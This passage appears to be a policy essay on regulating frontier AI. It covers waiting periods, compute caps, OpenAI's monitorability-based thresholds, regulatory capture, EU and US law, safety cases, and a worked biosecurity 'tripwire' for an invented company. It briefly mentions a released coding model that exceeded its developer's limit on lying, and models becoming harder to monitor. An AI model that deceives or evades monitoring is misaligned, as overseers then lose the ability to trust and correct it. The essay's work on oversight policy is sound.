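The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, supports risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators, and calls waiting periods promising. But Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, estimates that waiting periods would cause only short delays. In the group's model, a 60- to 90-day wait would delay full automation of AI research by about two months, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. This generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. A 14-day wait, kept in place throughout, would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

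The estimate for the six-week postponement of pretraining is only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. Amodei calls the same postponement "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. They are judging different effects. Anthropic may lose a large part of its lead over rivals in six weeks, but the arrival of dangerous abilities would hardly change because other research continues. Lifland's figures are medians of very wide ranges and depend on a model of unprecedented events, so they are more useful for comparing measures than for predicting dates.

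Lifland also doubts that regulators can judge whether a model's safeguards match its abilities. Given the current science of risk assessment, he expects disputed judgement calls, though he would still rather have a government make them than a company. His group would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A regulator could check this cap without settling how dangerous any model is, but it would also slow harmless research and wouldn't reward a company for better safeguards.

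The deeper disagreement is about how much time safety research needs. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would require an international agreement. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders would go further, with a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

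Mowshowitz mainly worries that the rules won't constrain companies. He supports mandatory risk reports but doesn't see how to specify them so that a reluctant company would find them hard to game, and he has the same doubt about required tests. A fixed threshold partly answers this objection, because a regulator can compare a score with a limit more easily than it can judge whether a report is candid.

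### OpenAI's call for limits

Hours after Amodei's essay appeared, OpenAI published its own proposal for shared standards, *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), the limits would change over time, and developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. Under the proposal, the criteria for passing the first threshold should focus on monitorability, meaning how well people can follow what a model is doing. OpenAI says this has become harder as models have improved.

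This would make stopping the default for the whole industry, since a developer would have to justify each step. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, together with other evaluations, as the indicator, but it doesn't give a number or say who would decide whether the safeguards are adequate. Altman calls the proposal a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

Rivals now have pretraining curves to compare. On 4 December, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in response to OpenAI's. He called loss, the quantity behind perplexity, an excellent research tool but said it has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

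OpenAI says it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. Shared thresholds would reduce that uncertainty, but according to Diario TI, OpenAI's proposal relies on agreement between companies and gives government no specific role. A company that signed could therefore leave when a limit began to put it at a disadvantage, as Anthropic left its own pledge.

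### Who checks the regulator?

Giving thresholds legal force creates its own risks. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, objects that Amodei spends pages on aligning AI but none on aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also fears regulatory capture. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he argues that only companies with large legal teams could comply, so the leading firms would write the rules and shut everyone else out.

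Some evidence supports this suspicion. Diario TI, again citing TechCrunch, reports that an Anthropic draft bill that became known in October would have overridden state laws. It also quotes Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, who says the company's lobbying aims for minimal oversight. But Amodei now says a federal law should mostly be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it shouldn't protect companies from lawsuits. Those requests would be odd if the aim were to make regulation easy for Anthropic. His rules would also cover only frontier developers, so they would exempt a start-up that builds on someone else's model, but not a new company trying to catch up with the leaders.

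The worry about unchecked officials is better supported. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) describes how the US government caused two of the most capable American models to go offline worldwide for 18 days in June. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes a de facto licensing system for AI models, based on a federal framework that the Trump administration still had not published in October.

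A published threshold constrains the regulator as well as the company. If an agency must state in advance which score blocks a release, a developer can challenge a decision that departs from that rule, and so can a member of the public who thinks the agency was too lenient. This is a reason to put numbers in the law even if the first ones turn out to be wrong.

### What the law already provides

The European Union has the broadest powers. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model and can test the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If the tests raise a serious concern about systemic risk, the Commission can order the developer to reduce the risk. A scientific panel of independent experts can also send the Commission a formal alert. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its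 worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Suppose the invented company has a turnover of $1 billion, and waiting six weeks for its filters would cost it $20 million. SB 53 caps the fine for a violation at $1 million, far less than the cost of waiting. The European maximum would be about $30 million, so waiting would be cheaper only if the company saw at least a two-in-three chance of paying the full fine. The power to recall a model probably deters the company more than either fine.

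The European act mainly covers models that developers put on the market. A research model that its developer never releases, like the one behind most of the July break-in, could easily fall outside it. Amodei's proposal to let regulators block training and internal use would cover such models.

Illinois will require audits from 2028. An auditor can check whether a company followed its own framework, and so could detect breaches like xAI's release of a coding model that exceeded the company's limit on lying. But if the framework requires only that risks be "acceptable", the auditor can confirm little more than that someone judged them acceptable. The 2028 start is also late, because at a doubling time of four months, METR's time horizon would grow eightfold in 2027 alone.

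Congress could replace some of these rules. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would require developers to submit to review by independent verification organisations, according to the September report *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The wider package that includes the act would also replace the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. Whether these changes strengthened thresholds would depend on the standards the reviewers used.

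### Safety cases

The main alternative to a threshold is a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain has required safety cases for offshore oil and gas installations since the 1990s, after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people. The operator must make the argument, and the regulator must accept it before work can begin.

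The invented company's safety case might start with the claim that releasing its model with filters adds less than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a biological attack. Three further claims support this one:

- No more than 50 malicious groups a year will try to use the model.
- No more than 5% of them will get past the filters.
- The model adds no more than 1 in 25,000 to the chances of a group that does.

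Each claim needs its own evidence, such as red-team results for the second and expert estimates for the third. A reviewer can challenge any of them, and if one fails, so does the argument. A threshold on test questions covers only the third claim. In a safety case, the developer must also address dangers that have no threshold, because a low score on one test isn't enough to argue that the whole use is safe.

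But a safety case still needs acceptance criteria. Without the 1 in 10,000 limit, the company could argue just as carefully that its model adds a 1 in 500 risk and call that safe enough. The supporting claims need limits too, since someone has to decide how many failed attacks establish the 5%. If the company chooses these figures while writing the argument, with a finished model waiting, it has the same problem it had on Friday.

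The argument may also be wrong. Suppose the yearly risk in a safety case is 1 in a million, but a reviewer thinks there is a 1% chance that the reasoning contains a serious flaw, in which case the risk would be 1 in 100. The overall risk is then about 1 in 10,000, nearly all of it from the possible flaw. Reviewers should therefore limit how much doubt about the argument they will accept, as well as how high the estimated risk can be.

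People who already believe a system is safe may not look hard for flaws. In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review, published in 2009, found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, largely because the people who prepared it assumed that a plane with decades of service was safe anyway. An AI developer could make the same assumption about a model whose predecessors caused no disaster.

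A company can combine the two methods by using a threshold to determine when it needs a safety case. The safety case then has to show that the safeguards bring the risk below a limit that someone else set beforehand. Google DeepMind's framework already uses a threshold this way for biological weapons.

### A complete tripwire

Here is what the invented company could have written in March:

| Part | Rule |
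|---|---|
| Indicator | The share of correct answers on 800 questions about laboratory work with dangerous pathogens |
| Value | 50%. A model counts as over the limit unless it gets 293 questions or fewer right |
| Method | An outside laboratory writes the questions and keeps them private. It tests the finished model once, with refusals switched off, after two weeks of trying to improve the model's performance |
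| Action | No release without filters that have stopped all of 60 persistent attacks by an outside team. If the model's true score could be above 80%, no release at all |
| Who decides | The head of safety, who doesn't report to the product team. Only the board can grant an exception, and it must publish its reasons before the launch |
| Alert | 176 correct answers (22%) in a test during training. The laboratory runs one every six weeks, and work on the filters must start within a week of an alert |
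| Review | 1 September, then every six months. If a review is late, the company releases no new models until it has finished |
| Revision | A looser limit needs new evidence about the danger or the test, the written agreement of outside experts, and published results for the latest model under both rules. It applies only to models whose training starts later |

The threshold's value comes from the tolerable risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, which allows a model without filters to add at most 1 in 500,000 to each group's chance of success. The company's own experts thought a model scoring 50% would add 1 in 100,000, which would make the yearly risk 1 in 2,000, so on their estimate the 50% limit was too loose. But suppose the outside experts agree with the biologist that the questions are easier than laboratory work, and judge that a model scoring 50% would add only 1 in 500,000. The 50% limit would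 then be about right. Suppose they also judge that a model scoring 80% would add 1 in 25,000, which is the most that filters stopping 95% of groups can offset.

The cut-off of 293 correct answers, or 36.6%, leaves room for error. The 95% confidence interval for that score reaches almost 40%, and the company adds 10 points in case the testers failed to bring out the model's full ability. The finished model is tested only once, so the engineer can't ask for a second run. The 60 failed attacks are roughly the number needed to support the claim that no more than 5% of groups get through.

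To set the alert, the company ran a drill and found that it needs ten weeks to fit the filters to a new model and test them. Adding the six weeks between tests gives 16 weeks, or just under four months. If the odds of a correct answer double every four months, the alert should be set at half the odds of the cut-off, a score of 22%. At that pace, a model that scored 52% in September would have been past the alert in March, and the filters would have been ready by June. The company repeats the drill at each review because the time it needs may change.

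The head of safety only has to compare a score with a number, so pressure can do little to change how the result is interpreted. The board can still make an exception, since no rule can foresee everything, but it has to defend the exception in public while people can still object. The review dates are fixed so that nobody can call a review because a model has failed, and they are close together because a test can become too easy for new models in less than a year. The company can tighten the limit at any time, without meeting the conditions for loosening it.

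If the company is large enough for SB 53 to apply, it can put the table in its published framework, and the state can then fine it for breaking the rule. It should also publish its estimate of 50 groups a year, and ask the experts for a lower limit if a government with better intelligence estimates that there are more.
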